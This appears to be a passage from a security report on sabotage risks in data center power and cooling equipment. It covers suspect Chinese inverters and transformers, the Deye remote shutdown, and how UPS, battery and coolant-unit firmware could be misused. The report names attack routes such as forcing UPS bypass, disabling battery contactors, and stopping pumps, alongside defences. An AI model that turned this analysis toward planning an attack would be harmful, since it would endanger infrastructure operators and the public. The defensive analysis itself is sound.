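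Finding no malicious radios in thirty inverters is good evidence that they are not widespread, but only weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose the laboratories chose the inverters at random and would have recognized any malicious radio. If one inverter in ten had contained such a radio, the chance of finding none would have been 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. If only one in a hundred had contained one, the chance would have been 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 74%. The inspection is weakest as evidence against a manufacturer altering only the units sent to one important customer, which is the case that would worry a data center operator most.

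The department also worded its finding narrowly, reporting "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined." That does not rule out firmware that shuts an inverter down on a certain date. In the same analysis, the department warned that complex supply chains leave openings for malicious parts. It considered a single compromised inverter unlikely to affect the whole grid. Manipulating inverters at many sites together could do more damage but would be harder.

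Within days of the Reuters report, a separate case emerged in Denmark, where unexplained components had been found in imported energy equipment. SolarPower Europe called for strict EU security rules. In early June 2025, the trade group Green Power Denmark ruled out any link with the inverters reported in the US and said the Danish equipment was not solar technology. Pv magazine did not identify the manufacturer or the purpose of the components, so its account adds little to the evidence about inverters.

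### Deye's remote shutdown and other known weaknesses

The best evidence that a manufacturer can turn off equipment it has already sold comes from a commercial dispute. From November 15, 2024, the Chinese manufacturer Deye disabled inverters in the US, the UK, Pakistan and several other countries, according to the German technology blog BornCity. The Washington Post reports that USCC later said the shutdown disabled several inverters in the US during a contract dispute. The screens displayed a message that owners could not use the inverter in their country and should return it to the supplier.

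Stephen Heins quotes the message in an essay and writes that Deye had in effect built remote-controlled cellular radios into the inverters. The shutdown does not show that, because an inverter connected to the internet through its owner's Wi-Fi could have received the same command. The message also reads like an attempt to enforce sales territories, which a manufacturer could do with a firmware setting.

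Deye's action was a misuse of legitimate access. It required no hidden part, and no one has shown that the Chinese government ordered it. It shows that a manufacturer has used its control over installed equipment against the owners, which the Reuters report does not establish. It also alerted those owners to the access, which a government hoping to use it in a war would have preferred Deye to keep quiet about.

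Ordinary security flaws give outsiders another way in. In 2025 the security company Forescout reported 46 vulnerabilities in products from three large inverter makers, Germany's SMA and China's Sungrow and Growatt. The findings are not evidence that the companies introduced the flaws on purpose. Manufacturers elsewhere have made similar mistakes. One product from the US company Enphase had built-in passwords that customers could not change, and an inverter from Austria's Fronius stored its password in a readable file.

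| Case | What investigators or owners saw | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters report, 2025 | Unlisted devices in some inverters and batteries | Possible hidden channel; purpose unknown |
| Danish equipment, 2025 | Unexplained components | Nothing firm; purpose unknown |
| Energy Department inspection, 2026 | Two of about 30 inverters differed from their documents | Inaccurate documents, in the department's view |
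| Deye shutdown, 2024 | Inverters stopped working in several countries | Maker's control over installed equipment |
| Forescout findings, 2025 | 46 vulnerabilities in German and Chinese products | Ordinary flaws |

No one has publicly documented a hidden radio installed for sabotage in any of these cases. The Deye case comes closest to sabotage, but the method was probably much simpler than a hidden radio.

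### The evidence behind the 2026 inverter determination

In July 2026, a group of US agencies convened by the White House concluded in a National Security Determination that foreign-made inverters posed an unacceptable risk to national security. The communications regulator, the FCC (2026), then added them to its Covered List, which stops new models from getting the authorization they need to be sold.

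Some of the determination's evidence concerns dependence on imports. *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that US-headquartered companies supplied only 7% of the country's inverter shipments in 2020. That figure was six years old by then, and it classifies companies by headquarters, so it does not show how many inverters came from China. A legal analysis on Mondaq cites the determination's estimate that more than 46 GW of US grid capacity relies on inverters. Both figures help show how much harm a successful attack or an export ban could do, but neither is evidence that an attack is likely.

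The determination also says that foreign companies, particularly in China, "may" be able to cut off solar power or push too much of it onto the grid, which could damage equipment and possibly cause an outage. It cites grid operators who warned about a coordinated attack. These judgments about capability are plausible, since an inverter that accepts remote commands can accept harmful ones.

Mondaq also cites one actual event, in which a foreign manufacturer remotely disabled inverters it had sold in the US and several other countries after a commercial dispute. It does not name the company, but the description matches Deye.

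The evidence that the FCC, Martin and Mondaq describe does not depend on hidden radios. The original definition covered inverters that could communicate through "Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth, or other similar connections," and manufacturers advertise most of these features. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* points out that the government restricted the products only months after its own laboratories had found no definitive evidence of malicious radios. One reason it could do so is that the laboratories were looking for hidden radios, while the determination is mostly about the risks of known connections.

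The determination applies to inverters from every foreign country, including allies such as Germany, not just China. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but according to *It Happened*, an analysis by the US law firm Stoel Rives, approval depends on disclosing the supply chain and committing to manufacture in the US, and doesn't involve an audit of the product's code. The policy is therefore weak evidence that any particular Chinese inverter is dangerous.

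The SunSpec Alliance's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance* (2026) welcomes the attention to security but says one could argue that the government has wrongly mixed security with trade policy. The Alliance sets communication standards for solar equipment and certifies products against them, so it has an interest in presenting certification as the answer. Even so, its comparison table rates certification's protection against unauthorized remote control as strong, provided someone has evaluated every remote interface, but its coverage of hardware parts as only partial. A certified inverter could therefore still contain a hidden radio.

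### What carries over to data centers

In August 2026, the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) narrowed the determination to inverters that work alongside the public grid and can feed power into it. The FCC's notice that month quotes the department's reasoning that an inverter with no grid connection can have only "local impacts", which the local system's operators can generally manage. A conventional UPS feeds only the servers, so it probably falls outside the new definition.

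This reasoning makes sense for the grid but gives little reassurance to a data center owner, whose whole concern is the local impact. The reference site has a 120 to 140 MW connection, so DNV's 3 GW is at least 21 times its load. An attacker would need to control 300,000 home inverters of 10 kilowatts each to reach 3 GW. Stopping one data center would take far fewer devices, but a data center has spare units, backup generators and full-time staff, which a home solar system does not have.

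The part of the Reuters report about batteries is the most relevant to data centers and the least tested. Battery energy storage systems usually stand outdoors, where a cellular radio can get a good signal. Reuters did not say whether the experts found the radios in these large systems or in smaller batteries. If a large system did contain a working modem, its control electronics would probably also connect to the facility network. An attacker might then be able to move from the battery to other equipment on that network without crossing the site's firewall. Sites that relied on the firewall to isolate their equipment would be the most exposed, because their operators might trust every message from inside the network.

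Neither the Reuters report nor the accounts of the Energy Department's inspection cover UPS units, chillers, coolant pumps, cameras or building controllers. A radio could fit inside any of them, but the evidence from solar inverters does not show that any of them contains one. A phone signal would also have more trouble reaching a UPS in an electrical room, surrounded by metal and concrete, than an inverter in a field.

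The Deye shutdown is more directly relevant to data centers. A company that maintains a UPS or cooling system through a remote connection may be able to disable it in much the same way, whatever the company's home country. The operator of a large data center has more power to prevent this than a homeowner. It can write limits into the contract, refuse the connection, or allow it only while its own staff are watching.

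Data centers are likely to have inaccurate equipment documents too. Two of about 30 inverters did not match their documents, a rate of roughly 7%. At that rate, a site with 300 networked devices would have about 20 that communicate in ways their manuals do not describe. The real rate could be quite different, since nobody has published a similar inspection of data center equipment. To find out, an operator would have to open some of the devices or scan the site for their signals.

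## Transformers, backup power supplies and batteries

An attacker who reaches a device through a hidden radio or an ordinary service connection can misuse only the parts that software controls. A conventional transformer has few such parts, all of them accessories. A UPS, however, relies on software to switch the servers between power sources, and a lithium-ion battery relies on software to prevent overcharging.

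### The transformer's core and its accessories

A large transformer consists of copper windings around an iron core, usually in a tank of oil that insulates and cools them. Alternating current in one winding creates a changing magnetic field in the core, and the field produces a voltage in the other winding. The number of turns in each winding sets the voltage:

output voltage = input voltage × (output turns ÷ input turns).

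A transformer with ten times as many turns of wire on the grid side as on the site's side reduces 138 kilovolts to 13.8. The core and windings have no processor, so no outside message can change what they do.

Many large transformers also have a tap changer, a motor-driven switch that adds or removes a few turns of the winding to keep the output steady while the grid voltage varies. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Power Transformers* (Rahimpour, Tusek and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a likely target because its commands travel over the substation's network. The paper's focus is the grid, where false commands that move the voltage the wrong way during heavy demand can cause a voltage collapse and a blackout.

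The effect on a single data center would be much smaller. Tap changers can typically adjust the voltage by about 10% in either direction, and software can't exceed a tap changer's range because the winding has no more turns to select. With a normal grid voltage, a 480-volt supply would rise to about 528 volts at most. UPS rectifiers generally tolerate a change of that size, and if the voltage drops too low for them, the battery takes over and the generators start. Pumps and chillers that draw power directly from the grid have less protection, and some might shut down.

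Fans and oil pumps are another opening. A controller starts them when the transformer warms up, so false temperature readings could keep them off. Rahimpour and colleagues cite an Australian standard under which every 6°C above the permitted temperature halves a transformer's expected life. The insulation then ages at

2<sup>(degrees above the limit ÷ 6)</sup>

times the normal rate. At 18°C above the limit it ages eight times as fast, and a transformer built to last 40 years lasts five. One month of this costs eight months of life, which is a poor return for a saboteur unless nobody checks the transformer for years. Severe overheating can ruin the insulation much sooner, but a separate thermometer with its own switch can disconnect the transformer first.

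The gas monitor is the transformer accessory that matters most to the history of this subject. Electrical discharges and hot spots break down the oil and paper inside a transformer's tank, leaving small amounts of gas dissolved in the oil. The monitor measures this gas and can warn of a fault long before the transformer fails. An attacker who tampered with the monitor could make a failing transformer look healthy, or make a healthy one look dangerous so that the operator switches it off unnecessarily. Rahimpour and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of two commercial gas monitors that identified possible ways in through a USB port, the substation network and remote access. The attacks in their survey are mostly hypothetical, based on how the equipment communicates rather than on incidents.

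Accessories like these are becoming more common wherever the transformers are made. Since about 2018, Germany's Siemens Energy and the Japanese-owned Hitachi Energy have launched transformers with built-in digital monitoring, and Reinhausen, also German, has launched a system for monitoring and controlling transformers. A transformer's core may stay in service for 40 years, far longer than most software companies support a product, so an owner could end up with old, unsupported electronics on a working transformer.

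### What protects a transformer

An attacker can also take a transformer out of service without touching it. Protective relays compare the current flowing into the transformer with the current flowing out, and a mismatch suggests a fault inside. If the attacker falsifies these measurements, a relay may open the circuit breakers and disconnect a working transformer. The breakers and relays may come from a different company, so removing a Chinese transformer would not eliminate this risk.

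Destroying the transformer is harder because several protective devices can work without software. The US Bureau of Reclamation's maintenance manual *Transformers* describes one called the Buchholz relay, which sits in the pipe between the main tank and a smaller oil reservoir above it. Gas from a fault collects in the relay and lowers a float, while a sudden rush of oil pushes a flap. Either movement closes a switch that can trip the breaker. Other transformers use a relay that reacts to a sudden rise in pressure, and a spring-loaded valve releases pressure before the tank bursts.

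These count as hardwired protection only if the installer connects them directly to the breaker. Some modern substations send the signal through a digital relay instead, so the protection again depends on firmware.

Even when they work perfectly, such devices protect the transformer by cutting off its power, so an attacker could still cause an outage. But the reference site could run on its generators while staff investigated, and an undamaged transformer could return to service within hours or days, while replacing a destroyed one could take years. E&E News' *China and America's 400-ton electric albatross* reported in 2019 that grid security planning centered on the roughly 2,000 US transformers that carry 345 kilovolts or more, because utilities cannot easily replace them.

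A remote attacker could do very little with most of the transformers on a data center campus. Of the 50 or so smaller units at the reference site, few would likely have a motorized tap changer. On transformers of this size, a technician usually changes the tap by turning a handle with the power off, and many have no cooling pumps. Judging by US imports, they are also the most likely to be Chinese-made. The two or three large transformers at the substation, especially their monitors, deserve far more of a security team's attention.

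### The transformer that went to Sandia

The best-known suspicion about a Chinese transformer concerns one meant for a substation at Ault, Colorado. The Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency that sells electricity in the western US, ordered it from JiangSu HuaPeng Transformer (JSHP) in September 2017. The transformer, which weighed about 250 US tons and cost nearly $3 million, never reached the substation.

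JSHP shipped the transformer from Shanghai to Houston in August 2019. Before the ship docked, WAPA told JSHP to cancel its plans to transport and install the transformer and said it would not need a warranty, according to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*. WAPA then sent the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department lab in New Mexico. About a month later, WAPA signed a $6.1 million contract with a Texas firm for a replacement, a second transformer and another large piece of substation equipment. Contract records list Croatia as the place of performance.

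The public learned of the diversion in May 2020, a few weeks after President Trump signed an order restricting foreign equipment on the bulk-power system (the high-voltage network and the generation that supports it). Behr and Vasquez (2020), in *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector*, wrote that the department had wanted to search the transformer for attack software, and their sources said the tests took place. They also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the suspect part was a monitor for the insulating oil.

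WAPA cancelled delivery before the transformer landed, so it cannot have been reacting to anything inspectors found inside the unit after arrival. The department may have diverted the transformer because it had intelligence about this unit, or because the unit was a convenient example of equipment it already distrusted.

JSHP's North American representative, Jim Cai, told Behr and Vasquez that WAPA had specified accessories from US and British manufacturers. Duane Highley, the head of a Colorado-based power supplier, said US companies had made most of the digital controls. If the suspect monitor was one of these, the concern was presumably that, despite its American make, somebody had tampered with it at the factory in China or in transit, or had added something to it.

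Cai denied that JSHP's equipment contained a back door. He said the company had delivered more than 7,000 transformers of at least 110 kilovolts worldwide without a cybersecurity incident, "not even this WAPA unit." He had not seen Sandia's results, and neither his denial nor the accusations were based on them.

WAPA's chief executive refused to tell Vice what had happened to the transformer, citing a rule that protects information about critical electric infrastructure. One theory was that the department wanted to copy the design to help American manufacturers, but security experts thought this unlikely. Cai suggested another explanation, that officials blamed a different JSHP transformer, in New Jersey, for an electrical fault that turned the New York sky blue in December 2018. Engineers told Vice that it was virtually impossible for that transformer to have caused the fault, which the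 utility traced to voltage-monitoring equipment at its own substation.

### Two claims about a back door

Joe Weiss, a control-system security specialist, claimed in a blog post on May 11, 2020 that a US utility had found electronics in a Chinese transformer that did not belong there, and that China could use them to cause an "Aurora" event or other damage whenever it chose. An Aurora event, named after a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, involves opening a circuit breaker and closing it again when a generator or motor has fallen out of step with the grid, which puts a violent strain on the machine.

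Conway, Lee and Shearer (2020) assessed the claim in *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7*, a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They found no source for Weiss's statement and no sign that he had first-hand access. They gave the claim a credibility score of zero, which on their scale means "cannot be determined"; a claim they thought improbable would have scored one. Vice therefore overstated the result when it described the paper as "dismantling" the claim.

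Their technical objection is stronger. Research on Aurora concerns rotating machines, and a transformer has no rotating parts in its core. Conway and colleagues knew of no published analysis of an Aurora attack from or against a transformer. An attacker might in theory use the transformer's communications to reach a breaker elsewhere, but Weiss did not say how.

Weiss also said the electronics turned up in acceptance tests at the site after delivery, but the WAPA transformer went from the port to a laboratory and, according to JSHP, the company never installed it. Weiss may have been describing a different transformer, or may have had the details wrong.

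A second claim came from Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council, who was better placed to know. In a July 2021 interview, he said that "they" found added hardware after the transformer reached the laboratory, and that it gave somebody in China "the ability" to switch the transformer off. *Complaint and Petition* (Mabee, 2021), a filing that asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to require tests of Chinese grid equipment, quoted him. Michael Mabee is a private citizen who campaigns on grid security, and the interview is the filing's only source for the finding.

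Saddler's position makes his statement more credible than Weiss's. He may have seen a classified report or repeated a colleague's summary, but the filing gives no source. His claim is also milder, since it involves switching a transformer off without damaging anything. That is physically possible, but a transformer has no off switch, so the hardware would have had to open a breaker or send a false alarm that led a relay or an operator to open one. An oil monitor connected to a breaker could do this, but one that only displayed readings would need human help.

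The government's later behavior can support either view. Some industry officials told Behr and Vasquez that federal leaders never warned the major power companies about the transformer. US imports of Chinese transformers above 10,000 kVA rose from 34 in 2019 to 66 in 2020, according to figures in Mabee's filing. If Sandia had found a remote off switch, other buyers of JSHP equipment would have urgently needed to know, so the silence is some evidence that it found nothing so clear. But officials could also have kept quiet to protect intelligence sources, and Mabee saw the same imports as proof of negligence.

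Mabee also looked into JSHP's American sales partner, Doubletree Systems. Doubletree sold substation monitoring systems too, and some of its marketing material described it as a company of the XJ Group, which belongs to China's state-owned grid operator. A buyer of monitoring software should want to know this, but it does not connect Doubletree to any suspicious part in the WAPA transformer.

FERC denied the complaint after three years. Secure the Grid, an advocacy group, criticized the decision and described Saddler's statement as the discovery of a back door, but conceded that many details of the findings remained undisclosed. The case is good evidence that the US government distrusted a Chinese transformer enough to give up using it. The public has not seen the test results needed to judge whether that distrust was justified.

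Conway and colleagues also gave three reasons why a government might not want to plant such a device. Attackers often make mistakes and need remote access to correct them. Discovery would damage the country's exports. And a hidden function needs a trigger, but a timer might go off at a bad moment and a remote signal might reveal the device. The argument is persuasive for ordinary espionage, where other ways in are easier, but less persuasive for a war, when a government may care little about lost exports and might accept a crude attack that works only once.

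### Inside the uninterruptible power supply

A UPS depends far more on software than a transformer does. Its rectifier and inverter contain electronic switches that open and close thousands of times a second. Firmware controls all of these switches and selects the path that power takes to the servers.

| Mode | Path from grid to servers | Effect of a grid failure | What selects the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
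| Double conversion | Rectifier, then inverter | Battery takes over with no gap | Firmware, as the normal setting |
| Eco mode | Electronic bypass switch, with the inverter on standby | Very short gap while the inverter takes over | Firmware, if the operator allows it |
| Automatic bypass | The same switch, with the inverter off or faulty | Servers lose power | Firmware, after a fault or overload |
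| Maintenance bypass | Hand-operated switches around the whole unit | Servers lose power | Staff |

If a UPS's inverter fails, an automatic bypass switch connects the servers directly to the grid within a few milliseconds, and they keep running without battery protection. Eco mode uses the same switch in normal operation. If it saves 2% of the power, the reference site would need about 2 MW less. However, the servers briefly lose power from the UPS when the grid fails. Mohammadi and colleagues put the response time of a conventional UPS at under 20 milliseconds, and a server's own power supply can usually bridge a gap of about that length.

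Malicious firmware in a UPS could cut power to the servers while the grid is healthy by stopping the inverter and keeping the bypass switch open. Suppose the reference site has 44 UPS units of 2.5 MW each and needs 40 of them. The four spares would not help if the same command shuts off all 44.

Staff can shorten such an outage by using the maintenance bypass. They can close its switches by hand to feed the servers from the grid or the generators, regardless of what the firmware does. They need to know the procedure and would have to repeat it on 44 units. Some sites also have small batteries in the racks that can power the servers for a few seconds, which is long enough to cover a brief fault but not for somebody to reach the switches.

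If an attacker forced every UPS into bypass, the servers would keep running, but at the next grid failure they would shut down before the generators could start. The attacker could wait for a storm so that the outage might look like bad luck. Operators would normally see a bypass alarm on their screens, so the attacker would also have to suppress it. A separate meter on the UPS output may help operators detect the bypass, because in bypass the output follows every small change in the grid voltage.

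A UPS could similarly report a full charge while its battery was empty or disconnected. Staff can test for this by disconnecting the grid supply and using an instrument separate from the UPS to measure how long the battery lasts. False warnings can also do damage if they lead staff to take healthy units out of service until too few are left.

A UPS that produced the wrong voltage could destroy many server power supplies while leaving most of the processors intact. The power supplies would be exposed to the wrong voltage first, and at least one more stage of conversion lowers the voltage before the current reaches a processor. Replacing thousands of power supplies would still keep a site out of action for some time, particularly if the operator had few spares.

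### What eco mode exposes the grid to

Eco mode lets more electrical disturbances pass between the grid and the servers, in both directions. During training, thousands of processors compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so a site's demand can rise and fall by tens of megawatts as often as once a second. Krajacic and colleagues simulated the effect of such swings on three model power grids.

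In the first, a data center with an average load of 150 MW ran in eco mode on a grid with 1,500 MW of total demand. The researchers timed the swings in the data center's demand to match the grid's natural rhythm and increased them by 10 MW at a time. Two stronger versions of the grid settled into a steady oscillation. In the weakest version, the voltage became unstable once the data center's demand was swinging 80 MW above and below its average. An ordinary stability check would not have revealed the danger, because this grid would have recovered easily from a small disturbance.

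The limit depended heavily on the timing of the swings and on damping (how quickly an oscillation dies away). Cutting the damping of the grid's generator to a tenth lowered the limit to swings of about 41 MW either way. At that damping, the limit rose to 75 MW when the swings were 10% slower than the natural rhythm, and to 136 MW when they were 10% faster.

These limits can be compared with swings at the reference site, though its average load is smaller than the 150 MW in the simulation. If training moves the site's computing load between 50 and 100 MW, demand swings 25 MW either side of the average. In the most extreme pattern that Krajacic and colleagues cite, demand varies between 10% and 100% of its maximum, which would be 45 MW either side. That exceeds the 41 MW limit, but this limit applies only on a weak, poorly damped grid when the swings occur at exactly the wrong frequency. With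 normal damping, the limit on the same grid is 80 MW, which the site could not reach even by switching all its computers fully on and off, though a campus several times as large could.

Running the UPS in its normal mode, double conversion, does not remove the problem. In the second model, the UPS ran this way and smoothed abrupt changes in demand, but the grid still oscillated. The two tests used different grids, so they do not show how much worse eco mode is.

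In the third model, two data centers in the same area roughly doubled the oscillation when their power use rose and fell together. When one lagged the other by half a cycle, the oscillation fell to about 3% of what a single site caused. Grid operators would benefit if neighboring sites coordinated their training runs.

These simulations all model ordinary training, and none includes a tampered UPS. A supplier that switched a site's UPS units to eco mode without permission would remove some smoothing, but the training software would still cause the power swings. The more practical danger for the owner is to the servers. In eco mode, they depend on the UPS to detect a grid failure and react within milliseconds, and the firmware that switches the UPS to eco mode also controls that reaction.

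### Batteries and the electronics that guard them

A UPS battery that can run the reference site's computers for five minutes holds

100 MW × (5 ÷ 60) hours ≈ 8.3 megawatt-hours (MWh).

That is about as much energy as 110 electric cars store, at 75 kilowatt-hours each. Divided evenly among 40 UPS units, it is about 210 kilowatt-hours per unit. A battery energy storage system that could power the same computers for four hours would hold 400 megawatt-hours, 48 times as much as the 40 UPS units combined.

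A battery's chemistry affects its danger as much as its size does. Lead-acid batteries, still the usual choice for UPS units in general, can overheat and give off hydrogen if overcharged. Their electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside the cell, is mostly water, whereas lithium-ion cells have a flammable electrolyte and store much more energy in the same space.

The battery-management system measures the voltage, temperature and current in a lithium-ion battery. It evens out the charge between cells, estimates how much energy is left and signals the charger when to stop. If a reading goes outside the safe range, the system disconnects the battery by opening a heavy switch called a contactor.

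If a lithium-ion cell becomes too hot, its materials begin to react with one another and release more heat, which speeds up the reactions. Cooling also increases as the cell gets hotter, but much more slowly, so beyond a certain temperature the cell produces heat faster than it can lose it. During this process, called thermal runaway, the thin layer that separates the electrodes fails, the cell short-circuits, and hot, flammable gas escapes. Heat from one cell can start the same process in its neighbors.

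Overcharging, physical damage, a manufacturing defect or outside heat can set off thermal runaway in a lithium-ion battery. The lithium iron phosphate cells in most large storage systems are harder to push into runaway than nickel-based cells, and they release less heat. The gas they release can still burn, or explode if it collects in a closed room.

The easiest way to misuse a battery-management system would be to open the contactors, which disconnects the battery. The system is supposed to do this whenever the battery's safety is uncertain, so a false temperature reading may be enough to trigger it. Nothing would burn, but the site would have no battery when the grid failed. Doing this at every UPS would have much the same effect as forcing them all into bypass.

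Starting a fire would be harder, because the charger would have to keep supplying current after the cells were full and the battery-management system would have to allow it. If different companies supplied the UPS and the battery, an attacker would probably have to compromise both. One manufacturer often supplies all the cells, inverters and controls in a battery energy storage system, so control of its updates might be enough to defeat both the charging and battery-management software. A hidden modem in the battery would be most dangerous in such a system, if it were connected to these controls.

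Independent cut-offs are the next obstacle. A fuse melts when the current is too high, as in a short circuit, but a battery can be overcharged at a current that the fuse is meant to carry. The battery therefore also needs a temperature cut-off and a voltage cut-off that has its own sensors and no firmware that an update can change. Gas detectors, ventilation, fire barriers and space between cabinets can stop a fire in one cabinet from spreading to other cabinets, but they do not prevent the first cell from failing.

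These protections work well against a harmful update sent years after delivery. They are weaker against a manufacturer that intended harm from the start, because it may have installed the cut-offs itself and could have left one out or set its limit too high. An owner can reduce that risk by adding a breaker and voltage relay from another supplier and testing them before connecting the battery.

The damage from a battery fire would depend on where the batteries are. Storage systems usually stand outdoors, where a fire might never reach the computers, and many sites keep UPS batteries in separate rooms. The rack batteries that Mohammadi and colleagues describe are right beside the servers but hold little energy. Running a 100 kW rack for one minute takes about 1.7 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of three electric bicycle batteries. Even a small fire there could spread smoke through a room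 of expensive hardware, and water from the sprinklers could ruin servers that didn't burn.

Investigators might struggle to tell such a fire from an accident. Defective cells and bad installation also cause thermal runaway, and the fire can destroy the electronics that recorded the last commands. Copies of the battery's readings and command history, stored on a computer away from the battery, would be some of the best evidence left.

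## Cooling equipment

An attacker can stop a data center's computers by disabling the cooling, even if the power stays on. Processors slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot, and in a liquid-cooled rack this can happen within seconds of the coolant stopping. This protection also makes it hard to destroy chips with heat, so sabotaged cooling would most likely cause an outage, and water is a bigger threat to the hardware than heat.

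### Why liquid-cooled racks overheat faster

Fans inside an air-cooled server draw in cool air from the room. If the chillers fail, the room's air has to warm up before the servers are at risk of overheating. ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers, puts the time constant of air-cooled servers at 5 to 10 minutes in its call for research, *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*. The time constant is roughly how long a server takes to complete two-thirds of its warming after the air around it heats up.

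The same document cites tests in which liquid-cooled servers at full load began to throttle (slow down to produce less heat) about 30 seconds after the coolant stopped. Those servers were rated at 160 watts or less. ASHRAE wants new tests on chips that produce up to 1,000 watts each because nobody has published data on how fast the coolant in high-density systems can safely warm up after a failure.

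Liquid-cooled servers depend more on shared equipment than air-cooled ones do. Pumps outside the servers usually push the coolant through them, so one failure can affect many racks (Davis and Bizo, 2023, *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*). Metal plates on the processors, and sometimes on the memory, typically remove only 70 to 80% of a server's heat. Fans remove the rest, so most liquid-cooled racks still need cold air.

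### What the coolant distribution unit controls

A coolant distribution unit passes heat from the racks to the chillers' water. It also regulates flow and pressure with automatic valves and variable-speed pumps, according to DCNN's *Liquid Cooling Technologies Driving Data Centre Efficiency*. Anyone who controlled the unit's firmware could misuse several of its settings.

| Setting | Normal purpose | Harmful change | Likely result |
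|---|---|---|---|
| Pump speed | Keep coolant moving through every rack | Stop all the pumps | Chips throttle or shut down within seconds |
| Valve position | Match the flow of cold water to the heat | Close the cold-water valve | Coolant warms up over a minute or more |
| Supply temperature | Keep coolant cool, but not so cold that moisture condenses | Set it too high or too low | Hotter chips, or water droplets on cold parts |
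| Leak response | Sound an alarm and, on some systems, close valves | Ignore a real leak or report a false one | More water damage, or a needless shutdown |

The effect of the supply temperature is easy to calculate. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) estimates a chip's temperature as

chip temperature = coolant supply temperature + heat × thermal resistance,

where thermal resistance is the number of degrees the chip warms above the coolant for each watt of heat. Suppose a 1,000-watt chip has a thermal resistance of 0.04°C per watt. With coolant at 27°C, the chip runs at 67°C. If the controller lets the coolant warm to 45°C, the chip reaches 85°C. Reducing the flow also heats the chip, because its thermal resistance rises.

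Whether 45°C is too hot depends on the design. ASHRAE's standard classes for coolant supply run from 20 to 50°C, and the cooling-hardware maker Frore Systems claims one of its products can cool current AI chips with 53°C coolant, according to *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026). A temperature limit fixed at the factory to suit every customer might therefore be too high to protect a particular site.

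Operators usually install at least one more unit than they need, which limits the damage from a single failure. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* describes three of the company's units serving 4 MW of cooling. At that ratio, the reference site would have about 75 units. ASHRAE notes that earlier studies found a partial loss of pumping much less serious than a total one. But as with the UPS, spares don't help if every unit receives the same harmful update.

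Trade figures do not show how many of these units come from China, and a unit's manufacturer may not be clear from its brand. Davis and Bizo write that server companies often deliver racks with their own coolant distribution units, which are sometimes rebranded products from another company. The same companies may refuse to approve their servers for use with anyone else's cooling equipment, so an operator who distrusts the unit can't always replace it.

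Commands can also come from software made by neither the server company nor the cooling supplier. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, says its own rack-management software coordinates firmware updates, power and cooling, and includes a component that carries out cooling actions. An attacker who took over such software might be able to misuse the cooling without compromising the coolant distribution unit's firmware.

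### How long the water lasts

Suppose the supply of cold water stops but the pumps keep running. The water already in the loop absorbs the heat and gets warmer. Warming a mass of water *m* by Δ*T* degrees takes

heat = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*,

where *c* is the specific heat of water, about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius. Computers that give off heat at a rate *P* produce *P* × *t* joules in *t* seconds. Setting the two amounts equal gives the time before the water has warmed by Δ*T*:

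*t* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T* ÷ *P*.

If 1,000 kg of water serves 1 MW of computers and can warm by 20°C before they overheat, then

*t* = 1,000 × 4,186 × 20 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 84 seconds.

An operator can gain more time by storing cold water in a tank. At the reference site, five minutes of cooling for the full 100 MW would take about 360 metric tons of water with the same 20°C margin.

The formula assumes all the heat goes into the water. If the cold plates capture only 75% of it, the time increases from 84 seconds to 112. The pipes and other metal also absorb some heat, which adds a little time. On a hot day, or after an attacker has raised the supply temperature, the water starts closer to its limit, which leaves less time.

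More importantly, the formula leaves out that chips throttle as they get hot. Suppose the computers halve their heat output once the water has warmed by 10°C. The first 10 degrees take 42 seconds and the next 10 take another 84, so the total rises to just over two minutes. If the chips then shut down, they produce almost no heat. The formula therefore estimates how long the computers can run at full speed, not how long until they are destroyed.

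### If the pumps stop

When the coolant stops moving, the water elsewhere in the loop is of little use because it no longer reaches the chips. Only the metal and the small amount of liquid beside them can absorb heat. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes that it takes 12,000 joules to warm a server with eight AI processors, including its metal and water, by 1°C. A server that draws 10.2 kW, like the H100 model used to size the reference site, would then warm by 20°C in

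12,000 × 20 ÷ 10,200 ≈ 24 seconds.

This is an average for the whole server, but the chips heat up first. If a 1,000-watt chip could pass its heat only to half a kilogram of copper, the copper would warm by about 5°C a second and use up a 20°C margin in four seconds. Davis and Bizo likewise estimate that most cold-plate systems have only seconds after the pumps fail. Some plates use a fluid that boils as it absorbs heat, which extends the time to 30–60 seconds.

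Vertiv says a high-power chip can reach its limit in less than a second. The company sells backup power for pumps, so it has a reason to stress the danger. A pump may also keep turning for a moment after it loses power, and ASHRAE lists how quickly the flow then falls as an open research question. But whether the margin is one second or 24, staff would not have time to diagnose the fault and restart the pumps.

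An ordinary power failure could have the same effect. Davis and Bizo write that, to save money, most data centers do not connect their cooling to a UPS, and that the cooling can take up to a minute to restart on generator power. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025), by contrast, describes a layout in which the UPS powers both the cooling and the servers. An owner would have to check each building's wiring diagram to see whether a UPS powers the cooling.

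The pumps need little backup power. Vertiv pairs each 4 MW block of cooling with a UPS rated at 90 to 120 kilovolt-amperes, so the reference site would need about 2.3 to 3 megavolt-amperes in total, or roughly 3% of its computing load. That would keep the coolant moving, but the chillers need far more power. If the chillers stay off, the longer estimate based on the water in the loop applies.

Pumps without this protection are also sensitive to low voltage. According to Vertiv, a drop of 10 to 15% can shut down a pump's motor drive. A misused tap changer can just barely cause a drop that large.

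### Shutdown, shortened life and water damage

An attacker with only software access could cause a shutdown by stopping the pumps, closing a valve or reporting a false leak. Operators would notice at once because the servers would go offline, but they might take much longer to find out why. If the hardware is undamaged, the site can restart as soon as staff restore the flow by hand or replace the controller.

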